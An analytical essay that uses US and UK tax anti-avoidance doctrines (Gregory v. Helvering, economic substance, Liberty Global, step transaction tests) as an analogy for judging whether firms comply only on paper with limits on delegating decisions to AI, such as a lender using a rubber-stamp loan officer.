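# Tax anti-avoidance doctrines as models for judging whether a human or an AI really decided

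## Limits on AI decision-making and how they can be met on paper only

Tax anti-avoidance doctrines are rules that let courts and tax authorities look past a transaction's paperwork and tax what actually happened. Judges and legislatures developed them over about ninety years in response to taxpayers who followed the words of a tax statute while defeating its purpose. An organisation can do something similar with a delegation limit, a rule that reserves a kind of decision for humans or attaches duties when an AI makes it. The organisation can appoint a human to sign and keep every form in order, yet leave the AI with the decision authority, meaning the power that in practice settles the outcome. Nobody appears to have applied the tax doctrines to this problem in full. The comparison is therefore an argument by analogy, separate from what courts, regulators and researchers have established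 about tax avoidance or AI decision-making.

### Why people want delegation limits

The broadest case for such limits comes from *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025). It argues that economies, states and cultures serve human interests tolerably well for two reasons. People steer these systems on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. The systems also need people: a government funded by taxes on wages has a reason to look after wage earners. AI that does the work and the thinking more cheaply weakens both this control and this dependence, even if no AI seizes power. Firms hand over decisions about investment, hiring and suppliers because their rivals do, and Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that keep strict human oversight to fall behind, possibly until they can no longer compete. Loss of human influence in one system then spreads to others, since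 economic power brings influence over regulation. They argue that the process could leave humans permanently unable to command resources or influence outcomes. A delegation limit that bound every competitor would remove the penalty for keeping humans in charge. It would also tempt firms to comply only on paper, because they would keep the speed of their AI while honest rivals paid for real human judgement.

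*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios, which it traces to a shared assumption of uninterrupted progress in AI. But people can want limits on delegating decisions to AI without relying on a forecast about civilisation. Someone turned down by a bank wants a person who can listen to an explanation and has the power to change the answer, and several legislatures have already acted for that narrower reason.

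### A waiting period, and what counts as help

The effect of one current proposal can depend heavily on how a single verb is read. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, sets out five principles for legislation on the most advanced ("frontier") models. One is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to improve the next generation of models. For perhaps 60 to 90 days after a significantly more capable model appears, its developer could not use it to enhance the capabilities of later frontier models, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. This is a temporary limit on delegation because it reserves a type of work for humans and older models.

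Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait, shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommends. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the difference to pressure on AI companies to keep pace. Lifland's *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) reports estimates from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that the longer wait would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and that a 14-day wait kept up throughout would delay it by about two weeks. The two-month estimate depends on an assumption Lifland describes as generous, that the wait would apply to every incremental improvement in a model, and compliance only on paper would shorten the delay.

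"Helps build" needs a definition, because self-improvement is, as Amodei grants, a spectrum. At one end, AI companies have for years used models to speed up the arithmetic on their chips and to write code for filtering data. At the other end, a model would build its successor with no human intervention or understanding. Most present work lies in between. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Claude, Anthropic's model, was writing more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase. An older model could keep writing that code during a waiting period, so a strict ban on the newest one is at least workable. Smaller contributions are harder to deal with. Suppose a new model, in its second week, reads an engineer's training plan and remarks that one of the planned experiments will fail, and the engineer drops it. The new model has written no code and trained nothing, yet if the remark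 saved a month of work, it did more for the next model than ten thousand lines of data-filtering code would have.

Exemptions raise the same difficulty. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* that Anthropic's 14-day wait covers research aimed at making future models more capable, while staff may still use the new model for safety and security work. Whether the wait applies therefore depends on the purpose of the research, and some research serves both purposes. For example, a method that stops a model from cheating on its training tasks makes the model safer and probably more useful.

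People who want to slow AI development have begun to draft rules that try to avoid this problem. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, look for a definition that would still work if companies adjusted or reframed their activities to escape it. They concede that the simplest robust answer would be to count everything an AI company does, and where their narrower definition must err, they want it to err by counting too much. Another approach avoids having to define help. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, proposes that a developer file a fingerprint of each saved version of a model with an auditor, then use that version only for safety testing until a fixed number of days has passed, starting at 10 and possibly rising to 90. An inspector could enforce most of that with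 a calendar and a log of uses. But the rule would ban a good deal of harmless work, and a developer could still stretch the label "safety testing". elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, describe a "deployment lag" under which a company could do AI research only with models of a certain age, or with models no more capable than those. That would settle which models may help, but not which activities count as AI research.

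### A lender that may not let an AI refuse loans

In a simpler hypothetical case from ordinary lending, the law bars AI from refusing loans, but a lender wants its AI to keep refusing them.

The lender begins with decomposition, which means splitting one decision into parts, none of which counts as the regulated decision. A model scores each application, and software recommends refusing every application that scores below a cut-off set by a committee of managers some months ago. Once an officer has confirmed the recommendation, a mail program sends the letter. The lender can truthfully say of each part that no AI refused a loan there, because the score is only a number, the cut-off is a policy that humans made without singling out any applicant, and the letter only reports an outcome.

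Another method is relabelling, which means giving a system or a decision a name that falls outside the rule. The lender's contracts and staff manual describe the model as "decision support", but the software stays the same.

The officer confirms 400 recommended refusals in an eight-hour day, which allows 72 seconds per applicant if the officer takes no breaks. Any file that takes ten minutes uses up the time for more than eight files. This is a case of advisory framing, since the lender presents the model's output as advice and the officer follows it almost automatically. Seventy-two seconds can be enough for a real decision, for instance when an applicant with no income asks for a very large sum, but it is hard to believe that all 400 files are like that.

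None of these three techniques is improper in itself. Large organisations have to split up decisions to function, plenty of software really is decision support, and sensible officers listen to good advice. The techniques are difficult to legislate against because a law that banned them outright would also catch lenders whose officers do decide.

### What firms might do under the EU AI Act

The closest existing study of such conduct is *Red Teaming AI Policy* (Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian, 2025), which looks for loopholes in the EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI. It lists examples of "avoision", a word for conduct on the line between avoidance and evasion. To be included, a manoeuvre must comply with the letter of the law, run against its intent and save the firm money. The paper cites estimates that compliance can cost as much as €400,000 for some systems, while fines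 for breach run up to €35 million or 7% of global revenue. Firms therefore have good reason to look for a way to avoid both expenses.

Yew and colleagues sort the possible manoeuvres by the part of the law they exploit:

| Target | How the manoeuvre works | Example from Yew and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The firm arranges its system so that the Act does not apply at all | Seed producers used radiation and chemicals to alter crops, which kept them outside EU rules on genetic modification |
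| Exemptions | The firm fits its work into a carve-out, such as those for research or open-source software | Japan killed about 330 whales a year under a scientific exemption from the whaling rules |
| Categories | The firm accepts the Act but claims a class with lighter duties | A developer markets a system for schools as a general-purpose model that happens to have educational uses |

The lender's techniques all have counterparts in AI decision-making. Yew and colleagues give an example of decomposition in which several AI models each tag a video, and a simple rule-based program outside the EU merges the tags into one label. Only that label enters the EU, so a firm could argue that no AI output was used there. They also point to the recruiting software company Workday, which has proposed rules that cover AI only where it is a "controlling" factor in a consequential decision. A firm that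 collects several AI signals before a decision could then say that none of them controlled it. The schools example in the table is a case of relabelling.

Yew and colleagues call advisory framing the human "veneer", and it is most relevant to the lender. Under the Act, an AI system must be machine-based and designed to operate with some autonomy, meaning a degree of independence from human involvement. A firm could put a person in charge of the system's output, describe that output as advice the person is free to ignore, and argue that the system depends partly on humans and has no autonomy of its own. Yew and colleagues mention a parallel in American medical regulation, where scholars have argued that placing a professional at the output end of a device can sometimes take it outside the rules. The veneer defeats the law's purpose because people tend to rely too much on AI advice, so the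 reviewer lets the machine's errors through. The Act's requirements for human oversight would also not apply to a system outside its scope, so the firm could use a token reviewer to avoid the duty to provide effective oversight.

The argument looks weak on the text of the Act. The definition lists recommendations among the outputs of an AI system, alongside predictions and decisions, so a model that recommends refusals would seem to fall within it whoever confirms them. A limit on delegation is more vulnerable to the argument. Whether the lender has broken its rule depends entirely on whether a human or an AI refused the loan, so having a human confirm the AI's refusals bears directly on whether the lender complied.

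These are predictions. Yew and colleagues report finding little documentation of avoision under the Act so far, and they use episodes from other fields, such as the seeds and the whales, to make their hypotheses plausible. The shortage of cases is weak evidence either way. The Act entered into force in August 2024 and, on the timetable they used, would take full effect only in 2027, so firms had few duties to avoid in mid-2025. Avoision is also hard to see from outside because the paperwork is in order. The taxonomy establishes that the openings exist and that a firm could profit from using them, but how many firms do so is unknown.

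### Evasion, avoidance and planning

Tax lawyers distinguish evasion from avoidance, a line that the word "avoision" blurs. Tax evasion is breaking tax law, usually by concealment or false statement, as when a shopkeeper leaves cash takings out of the accounts. Tax avoidance is arranging one's affairs to fit the words of tax law but defeat its purpose. For example, an investor sells shares on Tuesday to book a loss, having already arranged to buy them back on Wednesday. The sale took place and the tax return describes it correctly, but by Wednesday evening the investor holds what he held on Monday. Legitimate planning is using a choice that the legislature meant to offer, as when someone pays into a pension to get the tax relief on pensions. Under the three conditions that Yew and colleagues set, most of what they call avoision would be what tax lawyers call avoidance.

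Whether a taxpayer evaded or avoided tax determines what an investigator has to look for. In an evasion case, the investigator needs to find missing facts, such as hidden cash. Finding them mostly settles the argument, and a prosecution may follow. In an avoidance case, the facts may all be in the file already, and the dispute is about what they amount to. A taxpayer who loses typically pays the tax with interest, and sometimes a penalty.

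If the lender's log records 400 reviews but the officer opened only 30 of the files, the log is false, and a competent audit will expose it. If the officer opened all 400, spent 72 seconds on each, and the log gives those times, an auditor will find no false entry. Somebody then has to judge whether what happened was a human decision.

Tax planning also has a counterpart in AI decision-making. The law in the example forbids only refusals by AI, so the lender may let its model approve loans and send every other application to officers with ample time and full authority. That seems a fair use of what the law permits. But an officer who receives only these applications knows before reading them that the model did not approve them. Where planning ends and avoidance begins depends on what the legislature was trying to protect, and honest people will read the same statute differently on that point.

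Tax law's general answer to avoidance is substance over form, which means judging an arrangement by what it does rather than by its label or paperwork. A court applying this principle would disregard the investor's sale and treat the lender's refusals as the model's decisions. However, the principle does not include a method for identifying the substance, and the doctrines differ in how they do so.

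- Under a purpose-based test, a court asks why someone made an arrangement: the investor sold the shares only to book a loss.
- Under an effects-based test, a court asks what difference an arrangement, or a person in it, makes to the outcome: the investor held the same shares before and after.

Under the first test, an investigator would read the memos in which the lender's managers explained why they hired the officer. Under the second, the investigator would find out how many of the 400 applicants would have received a different decision without the officer. The two tests can give different answers, because an officer hired in good faith may confirm everything, while one hired only to satisfy the lender's lawyers may be stubborn and reverse one refusal in five.

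Tests built to find out what a transaction really was may not show who really made a decision. With the shares, a court has plenty of evidence, since the buy-back was arranged in advance and anyone can compare Monday's holding with Wednesday's. An officer's decision leaves less evidence. The signature looks the same whether or not the officer thought about the case, and where a careful officer would have agreed with the model anyway, the applicant gets the same letter whether or not this officer weighed the case.

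## Sham transactions and economic substance

### Gregory v. Helvering

In 1928 Evelyn Gregory owned all the shares of United Mortgage Corporation, which held 1,000 shares of Monitor Securities. She could sell the Monitor shares at a large profit, and she wanted the money for herself. If United Mortgage sold them, it would owe tax on the gain, and Gregory would owe a surtax when it paid her the profit as a dividend.

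Gregory instead set up a new company, the Averill Corporation, in Delaware on 18 September. Three days later United Mortgage transferred the Monitor shares to Averill, and Averill issued all its own shares to Gregory. She dissolved Averill on 24 September, six days after creating it and without its having done any other business. This left her holding the Monitor shares, which she immediately sold for $133,333.33. After subtracting a cost of $57,325.45, she reported a capital gain of $76,007.88, on which she owed much less tax than she would have on a dividend.

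The tax statute let shareholders receive shares untaxed under a plan of reorganisation. A reorganisation occurred, among other cases, when one company transferred some or all of its assets to another and the first company or its shareholders controlled the second immediately afterwards. United Mortgage had transferred some of its assets to Averill, and Gregory, its only shareholder, controlled Averill, so the transfer literally met the definition. The Board of Tax Appeals, which heard the dispute first, ruled for Gregory. Every step had really happened, and the Board thought that such a detailed statute left little room for inferences about purpose.

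In *Helvering v. Gregory* (1934), Learned Hand reversed that ruling. He accepted that people may arrange their affairs to pay as little tax as possible, but said that the words of a statute can mean more together than separately, "as a melody is more than the notes". Congress wrote the exemption so that businesses could merge, divide or rearrange their holdings without a tax bill halfway through, and assumed they would do so for reasons connected with running the business. The Supreme Court unanimously agreed in *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935). It held that what Gregory did, leaving her tax motive aside, was not "the thing which the statute intended", because the transfer had nothing to do with either company's business.

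Neither court punished Gregory for wanting to save tax. If she had split off a working business and saved as much, she would have kept the saving. The courts asked whether the transfer had any business purpose, and they answered mostly by looking at what Averill did during its six days. Both the purpose-based and the effects-based tests of later tax law can therefore be traced to the case.

### Shams in fact and shams in substance

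The tax commissioner had treated Gregory's steps as if they had never taken place. Hand thought this went too far, because Averill was a legal person, ownership of the shares did pass to it, and all the steps "were real". He still called them a sham because they formed no part of either company's business.

Tax lawyers now distinguish two kinds of sham. A sham in fact is a transaction that never happened, such as a loan that nobody made but on which a company deducts interest. A sham in substance happened as documented but changed nothing except the tax. In the lender's case, a review is a sham in fact if the log records it but the officer never carried it out. If the officer opened the file and confirmed the refusal without considering it, the review is at most a sham in substance.

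Some critics think courts should act only when a taxpayer has misdescribed the facts. *"Form" Determines "Substance" (2022)* repeats an old illustration about a subsidy for cows. If someone claims the subsidy for a dog, a court may say that the animal is not a cow. But if rich people buy cows only to collect the subsidy, they do own cows, and a judge who refuses to pay them is rewriting the statute. The article therefore calls on the Supreme Court to overrule *Gregory* so far as it lets judges deny benefits to taxpayers who complied with the text. The illustration is persuasive when the buyer keeps the cow, but Gregory's conduct was closer to borrowing a cow for an inspection, which a legislature probably does not mean to subsidize. The critics would reply that the legislature can add a minimum period of ownership, as legislatures often do after someone finds such a gap.

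### The two prongs of section 7701(o)

Courts developed the economic substance doctrine from *Gregory* and later cases. This US rule denies tax benefits to transactions unless they have both a real economic effect and a non-tax purpose. It was judge-made law for 75 years. In 2004, a federal trial court suggested in *Coltec* that judges breach the separation of powers when they use the doctrine against a taxpayer who has complied with the tax code. A higher court set that ruling aside in 2006, but concern about it was part of why Congress wrote the doctrine into the code in 2010, as section 7701(o).

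Where the doctrine is relevant, a transaction has economic substance only if it passes both prongs of a test:

- The transaction must change the taxpayer's economic position in a meaningful way, apart from its effects on federal income tax.
- The taxpayer must have a substantial purpose for entering into it, again apart from those effects.

The first prong concerns effects, so a company fails it if its economic position did not change, even if it sincerely hoped to win new customers. The second concerns purpose. A company whose managers thought only about tax fails it even if its position did change.

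Taxpayers often try to pass the test by pointing to a profit, so the statute also limits when profit counts. The present value of the expected profit, after fees, must be substantial in relation to the present value of the expected tax benefit. Suppose an adviser offers a company an investment that should earn $400,000 before tax, charges $300,000 for arranging it, and promises tax savings of $10 million. The expected pre-tax profit is $100,000, or 1% of the tax benefit. If the profit will arrive only after five years, it is worth about $78,000 today at a discount rate of 5%, and the ratio falls below 0.8%. A court would almost certainly disregard a profit that small.

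If the profit were $5 million and the tax benefit the same, the ratio would be 50% and the company would have a respectable case. Congress fixed no percentage, so ratios in between are open to argument. Failing the comparison does not settle the matter, because the company may have another purpose, such as entering a new market. Without the comparison, an adviser could put a government bond inside any tax shelter and call the interest an economic effect. *Federal Tax Procedure Blog's Liberty Global's Tax Scam Fails in Tenth Circuit (2026)* treats the profit rules as part of Congress's response to arguments taxpayers had made in earlier cases.

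### Project Soy

The most thorough recent dispute about section 7701(o) concerns Liberty Global, Inc., an American telecommunications company with a British parent, Liberty Global plc. Through subsidiaries, the American company owned most of Telenet Group Holding, a Belgian company that owned the cable business Telenet Group. *TaxProf Blog's Liberty Global and the Economic Substance Problem (2026)* explains that the group wanted to move the Belgian business from the American company to the British parent without paying US tax, a problem many tax practitioners have faced.

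The company's solution, code-named Project Soy, exploited a mismatch in the 2017 tax reform. Under the reform, American owners pay tax each year on most earnings of the foreign companies they control, but only if an American shareholder still owns the company on the last day of its tax year. The law also lets an American company deduct dividends from its foreign companies, and it treats the gain on the sale of a foreign company as a dividend, up to the amount of that company's earnings. A group could therefore give a foreign company very large earnings on paper and sell it a few days before the year ended. The earnings would escape the yearly tax because no American shareholder owned the company on the last day, but they would still let the group deduct the gain as a dividend.

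According to the majority and dissenting opinions in the Tenth Circuit's *Liberty Global, Inc. v. United States* (2026), the group carried out four steps in four days in December 2018:

1. Telenet Group reduced the recorded value of its shares by $4.6 billion, which gave its owner, Telenet Group Holding, a claim against it for money.
2. Telenet Group Holding bought a financing company from Telenet Group for $4. The financing company had lent money to Telenet Group.
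3. Telenet Group replaced some of its ordinary shares with debt and debt-like preferred shares, and changed its Belgian legal form. US tax law had until then ignored the boundary between Telenet Group and its owner. It now recognised two companies, so debts between them came into existence for tax purposes and the owner recorded a gain of $4.6 billion.
4. On 28 December a subsidiary of the American company sold Telenet Group Holding to the British parent for a $3.2 billion promissory note, at a gain of $2.4 billion.

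The trial court put the earnings from the first three steps at $4.8 billion, more than enough to cover the gain in the fourth. Project Soy was the company's sixteenth version of the plan. Its executives knew that the Treasury meant to close the gap and could do so retroactively until the end of June 2019. The Treasury issued such a regulation in time. The company at first complied and paid, but two months later it amended its return, claimed a deduction for the whole $2.4 billion and sued for a refund of nearly $110 million.

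The company won the first round in 2022, when the trial court struck down the regulation because the Treasury had skipped the public consultation that the law requires. The government then turned to section 7701(o). Unusually, the company conceded both prongs of the doctrine, admitting that the first three steps did not meaningfully change its economic position and served no substantial non-tax purpose. It argued only that the doctrine was not relevant to Project Soy, because steps such as forming a corporation are basic business transactions. A congressional report had listed such transactions, and practitioners call that list the "angel list", according to the law firm Covington.

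The trial court ruled for the government in October 2023, and the Tenth Circuit affirmed by two votes to one on 21 April 2026. Judge Murphy wrote for the majority that the doctrine is relevant when a taxpayer uses the code mechanically to obtain a benefit that Congress did not intend. The company had not tried to show that Congress intended this benefit. The majority also examined Project Soy as a single transaction, under a definition that includes a series of transactions, and held that the whole was plainly not basic, even if its parts were. Otherwise, Murphy wrote, advisers would learn to protect any scheme by putting a basic transaction inside it. Disregarding the first three steps also eliminated the earnings they had created, which left the company with a taxable gain of $2.4 billion.

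The concessions limit what anyone can learn from the case about the two prongs. As Covington points out, the appeal did not address how to apply them once the doctrine is relevant. *Liberty Global* is mainly about whether the doctrine is relevant.

### The relevance threshold

Courts must first decide whether the economic substance doctrine applies to a transaction at all. Section 7701(o) covers only transactions "to which the economic substance doctrine is relevant", and it requires courts to decide relevance as if Congress had never enacted the section. This gives them little guidance, because no earlier court had used the word "relevant". The trial judge in *Liberty Global* concluded, "[a]t the risk of tautology", that the doctrine applies when a transaction lacks economic substance. The majority on appeal called the company's complaint about this a red herring, because the judge had in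 any case found that Project Soy defeated Congress's intent.

Judge Eid dissented. She wrote that if the doctrine is relevant whenever a transaction fails the two prongs, Congress need not have included the relevance condition. In the older cases where courts had used the doctrine, she found that the disputed benefit always depended on a word about economic reality or motive. Gregory had to show a reorganisation. In a 1960 case the taxpayer had to show "indebtedness", and in others a "loss" or an "owner". On this view, the doctrine helps a court decide whether the taxpayer really did what such a word describes, and has no role where Congress offers a plain choice of form or date. Congress often encourages people to act for tax reasons alone, as with clean energy credits, and a court that required another reason would undo the incentive.

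Eid then applied her test to each step. The company had a real gain and was free to choose when to sell. The government called the earnings from the third step artificial but admitted it would have taxed them if the sale had taken place on the last day of the year. Eid asked how selling on 28 December instead of 31 December could make the earnings artificial.

It is a good question, and the majority does not really answer it. A possible answer is that "artificial" was a poor label for the real complaint, which was that Telenet's rise in value should have been taxed once in the US, either on the earnings from the third step or on the gain from the fourth, and Project Soy avoided tax on both. But that argument is about the purpose of the 2017 reform, and Eid thinks judges should leave such arguments to Congress. She warned that the majority had handed the government a "blank check". Her own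 test also has a drawback, because it would leave tax revenue exposed to any scheme built entirely from dates and elections until Congress noticed.

Liberty Global asked the full Tenth Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling would cause broad confusion, according to *Bloomberg Tax's Liberty Global Wants Redo of Its $110 Million Tax Refund Appeal (2026)*. The court refused on 17 August 2026, with three of the twelve judges, Hartz, Tymkovich and Eid, dissenting. News coverage had not mentioned a petition to the Supreme Court by early December, but that does not rule one out. The usual 90-day period ended in mid-November, and a justice can extend it by up to 60 days. After the April ruling, the law firm Davis Polk had thought the Supreme Court somewhat unlikely to take the case because the federal appeals courts did not yet disagree about section 7701(o).

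The United States Tax Court, a specialist court, takes a different view. In *Patel v. Commissioner* (November 2025), it held unanimously that the statute requires a finding of relevance separate from the two prongs. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance (2026), an advocacy group that wants a narrow doctrine, counts 18 judges behind that holding. In a brief to the same court, it argues that taxpayers need a clear threshold because good faith does not excuse the penalty Congress attached to the doctrine. Davis Polk expects taxpayers outside the Tenth Circuit's territory to be able to rely on *Patel*, and adds that the Tax Court might reconcile the two rulings by using what Congress intended as the test of relevance. Until then, whether a judge must decide relevance separately may depend on where the taxpayer lives.

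In *Summa Holdings v. Commissioner* (2017), a lack of substance did not count against the taxpayer, because the statute itself provided for it. Congress had created a special type of company, the domestic international sales corporation, which could lower exporters' tax bills without doing anything. A family business used one to move money into tax-advantaged retirement accounts, and the tax authority tried to recharacterise the payments. The Sixth Circuit, another federal appeals court, refused to allow this because Congress had designed these companies to be "all form and no substance".

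The majority and Eid in *Liberty Global* read the Sixth Circuit case differently. The majority treated it as an exception because Congress had expressly authorised empty transactions there and had done nothing similar in 2017. Eid replied that the Sixth Circuit had admitted Congress might have overlooked the combination with retirement accounts, and had said this made no difference. She seems right about what the Sixth Circuit wrote, but the majority can still say that Congress had at least chosen each of the two empty forms, while nobody in Congress had chosen the mismatch behind Project Soy.

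*Perrigo v. United States* complicates the second prong instead. A drug company assigned contractual rights in generic medicines to a foreign affiliate while an American affiliate kept the right to distribute them, so most of the profit on American sales went abroad. A federal court in Michigan ruled for the company. According to Davis Polk, the judge called the purpose prong undemanding and found it met because the company wanted to profit from selling the medicines. But nearly any company could claim that purpose for its business as a whole. Viewing the transaction broadly hurt the taxpayer in *Liberty Global* and helped the taxpayer in *Perrigo*, so much depends on which activity's purpose the court examines.

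### Applying both prongs to the lender's officer

No court has applied section 7701(o) to a loan officer's decisions, and its wording would have to be adapted. For the lender whose officer confirms 400 of the model's refusals a day, "apart from federal income tax effects" would become "apart from satisfying the delegation limit".

The first prong also needs a different subject. In tax it concerns the taxpayer's own position, but the officer's salary changes the lender's position from the first month without showing that the officer decides anything. Tax law avoids a similar mistake by counting an adviser's fees as an expense. Because the limit protects applicants, the test should compare what happens to them with and without the officer. If the same 400 people would get the same letters, and none of them could have reached anyone with the power to reopen the file, the sign-off only satisfies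 the rule. An inspector could check how many refusals the officer reversed, whether the officer sees anything beyond the score, and whether the officer may reverse a refusal without asking a manager.

One test for the second prong is whether the lender would keep the officer if the legislature repealed the limit. A lender that had people check refusals long before the law, because wrong refusals lose good customers, evidently has another purpose. That purpose will be harder to show if the lender created the post in the week the law took effect.

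A human review should not always need a purpose beyond compliance. Gregory and Liberty Global could both have done nothing and paid the ordinary tax, so it makes sense to ask whether their transactions had another purpose. A lender that wants to refuse loans has no such choice, because the limit requires a human. Many landlords install fire doors only because the law requires them, and the doors still hold back a fire. An officer hired purely for compliance may likewise do everything the legislature hoped for. If the second prong were copied literally, the lender would fail it for obeying the law. The question from *Gregory* transfers better, because it asks whether the review is what the legislature intended or only a signature that resembles it.

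Evidence would be another difficulty, because few lenders will admit, as Liberty Global did, that their steps were empty. Davis Polk advises companies to keep evidence from the time of a transaction that shows their non-tax reasons for it. That is reasonable advice for an honest client, but a dishonest lender could follow it just as easily by filing a memo about quality control on the day it hires the officer. The first prong, which concerns effects, is harder to satisfy with memos, although a lender can stage effects too.

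In *Liberty Global*, the court could disregard three steps and tax what remained, a sale at a known gain. If an inspector concludes that the officer's sign-off is a sham and disregards it, what remains is a refusal by the model, which the law forbids. But that does not give the applicant a loan, and a person still has to decide the application.

For a limit on AI decisions, the relevance threshold would depend on how the limit is worded. If a law says that no AI may refuse a loan, a court has to determine who refused it. That is a question about reality, as it is with "loss" or "indebtedness", so even Eid's narrow test would let the court look behind the signature. A law that requires only a licensed officer's signature on every refusal is closer to the law on export companies in *Summa Holdings*. A lender that obtains the signature has arguably complied, because the legislature asked only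 for a form. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance also argues that a specific anti-abuse rule displaces the general doctrine. By the same reasoning, a general test of substance would add little to a limit that defines what a human reviewer must do.

#### An officer who alters 4 of 10,000 recommendations

At 400 files a day, the officer takes 25 working days to review 10,000 AI recommendations, so four changes come to about one every six days. The override rate, the share of recommendations that the officer changes, is 0.04%. By analogy with the profit comparison, this looks far too low to show that the officer really decided, since even the $100,000 profit was 1% of the tax benefit, a ratio 25 times as high.

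The analogy is unreliable here. Profit and tax savings are both sums of money, so a court can divide one by the other to see how much the deal was worth without the tax savings. Dividing reversals by recommendations shows how often the officer disagreed, which depends on how often the model was wrong. The same override rate can therefore result from good or poor review. Suppose a careful second review finds that five of the 10,000 recommendations were mistakes, including the four that the officer changed. The officer caught 80% of them, which is good work. If the second review finds 500 mistakes, including the same four, the officer caught 0.8% and let 496 people receive wrong refusals.

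Even the first result is not conclusive. The profit comparison exists because advisers learned to add a little profit to a deal, and a lender could just as easily tell its officer to reverse one refusal a week. An inspector would want to know why those four files stood out and whether the officer had chosen them. A reversal made after the officer phoned an applicant and found that the model had misread a payslip is much better evidence of a real decision than one made on the last day of the month with no note on the file.

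#### A signature that the law wants only for accountability

Suppose the legislature is content to let the AI decide every application but wants a named person to answer for the results. The officer changes no outcomes, and the lender has the officer sign only because the law requires it. If section 7701(o) is translated literally, the signature fails both prongs. Yet it may do what the legislature asked, and a regulator who treated it as a sham would make the mistake the Sixth Circuit refused to make in *Summa Holdings*.

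Such a signature can still lack substance. It is meant to give someone a reason to care whether the model works, and to give the regulator a person who must explain when it does not. An officer who could lose a licence has that reason even without reading each file, and might insist on regular tests of the model before signing anything. The signature achieves far less if the lender hires contractors for six weeks each, agrees to pay any fines they incur and replaces them before complaints arrive. The regulator should check what the signer stands to lose, and for that it needs the contractor's terms of employment more than the loan files.

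## Treating several steps as one transaction

The lender that splits a refusal into a score, a cut-off and a letter is counting on an inspector to look at each part separately. Under the step transaction doctrine, courts tax formally separate steps as one transaction when the steps belong together in substance. The Tax Adviser's *Step transaction doctrine* quotes the US Tax Court's explanation, in which a taxpayer going from point A to point D stops at B and C only to lower the tax. A court may ignore or rearrange those stops and tax the direct journey.

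Courts have never agreed on a test for when to treat several steps as one transaction. Sancilio (2016), discussing this doctrine alongside economic substance, describes the many formulations as vague, overlapping and conflicting. Most American judges choose among three tests.

### The three tests

The narrowest test is the binding commitment test, under which a court joins two steps only if someone taking the first was already obliged to take the second. It comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Commissioner v. Gordon* (1968). A telephone company had moved its business in three states into a new company, then offered its own shareholders the new company's shares for $16 when they traded at about $26. The shareholders would have owed no tax on the discount if the telephone company had distributed at least 80% of the new company's shares. It offered about 57% in 1961 and the remaining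 43% in 1963.

Two families of shareholders argued that the offers were one distribution of 100%. The Court disagreed, because in 1961 the company had said only that it expected to sell the rest within about three years. The Court said that for a transaction to count as a first step, "there must be a binding commitment to take the later steps". Otherwise nobody could have worked out the tax for 1961 until some unknown later date.

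This test is predictable, but taxpayers can defeat it by leaving the obligation out of the contract. An American court said in 1969 that the doctrine would be a "dead letter" if it covered only steps the parties had bound themselves to take. The Tenth Circuit said in *Associated Wholesale Grocers v. United States* (1991) that courts had seldom used the test since *Gordon*.

The end result test is the broadest. The U.S. Tax Court's *Penrod v. Commissioner* (1987) describes it as combining steps that the parties planned from the start as parts of one deal with a particular outcome. A court applying it must determine what the parties intended when they took the first step.

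Under the mutual interdependence test, a court joins steps if the legal relations created by one of them "would have been fruitless without a completion of the series". The grocery group in the Tenth Circuit case wanted to deduct a loss of about $2.35 million on a subsidiary, which the law did not allow if the group wound the subsidiary up. So it merged the subsidiary into a buyer's company and immediately bought back everything except one supermarket. A clause in the merger agreement would have cancelled the merger automatically if the buy-back agreement ended first. The judges treated that clause as strong evidence that neither step made sense alone, and they held that even a valid business purpose would not have stopped them from joining the steps.

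Two sales of McDonald's restaurants in the 1970s show where the tests differ. In both, the owners exchanged a group of restaurants for shares in McDonald's Corporation and sold nearly all the shares within nine months. Owners who swap a company for shares in the buyer can usually postpone the tax, because they still have an investment. If the swap and the later sale were one transaction, the owners had in effect sold the restaurants for cash.

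In *McDonald's Restaurants of Illinois v. Commissioner* (Seventh Circuit, 1982), the owners had wanted cash all along. McDonald's preferred to pay in shares for accounting reasons, so it agreed to include those shares in a planned public offering. The Tax Court treated the steps as separate because the owners had never promised to sell. The Seventh Circuit reversed. It asked whether the merger would have happened without the guarantee that the owners could sell their shares, and thought it certainly would not.

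The owners in *Penrod* sold 90% of their shares eight months after the swap, but the U.S. Tax Court found no plan to sell. McDonald's had proposed the deal, and Jack Penrod, who led the group, never asked for cash. Five months after the swap, he was still arranging a loan for a new restaurant chain with about $2 million of the shares as security. The court therefore treated the steps as separate under both of the wider tests. Later regulations effectively overruled both cases on the tax treatment of such sellers, but courts have continued to cite the cases on the doctrine.

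### From *Ramsay* to *Mawson*

British judges developed their own version later. In *Ramsay (W T) Ltd v Commissioners of Inland Revenue* (1981), a House of Lords case, a farming company with a taxable gain bought a ready-made scheme to produce a matching loss. Lord Wilberforce kept the old principle that people owe tax only when clear words in a statute impose it, but said that courts may read those words in light of the statute's context and purpose. He also said that courts did not have to examine a scheme one step at a time if the parties meant it to work as a whole.

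The Lords went further in *Furniss v Dawson* (1984). According to the accountancy body ACCA, the shareholders of two family companies had found a buyer and agreed a price. They then exchanged their shares for shares in an Isle of Man company, which sold the family companies to the buyer. The Lords taxed the shareholders as if they had sold directly. Lord Brightman in effect rejected the binding commitment test, saying that an informal arrangement would not protect a taxpayer even if it contained the words "this is not a binding contract".

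*Craven v White* (1988) limited when courts could treat several steps as one transaction. Here too, the sellers had put an Isle of Man company in the middle, but they were still negotiating at the time and might have ended up with a different deal or none. The Lords held, by three votes to two, that the eventual sale was not part of a pre-ordained series.

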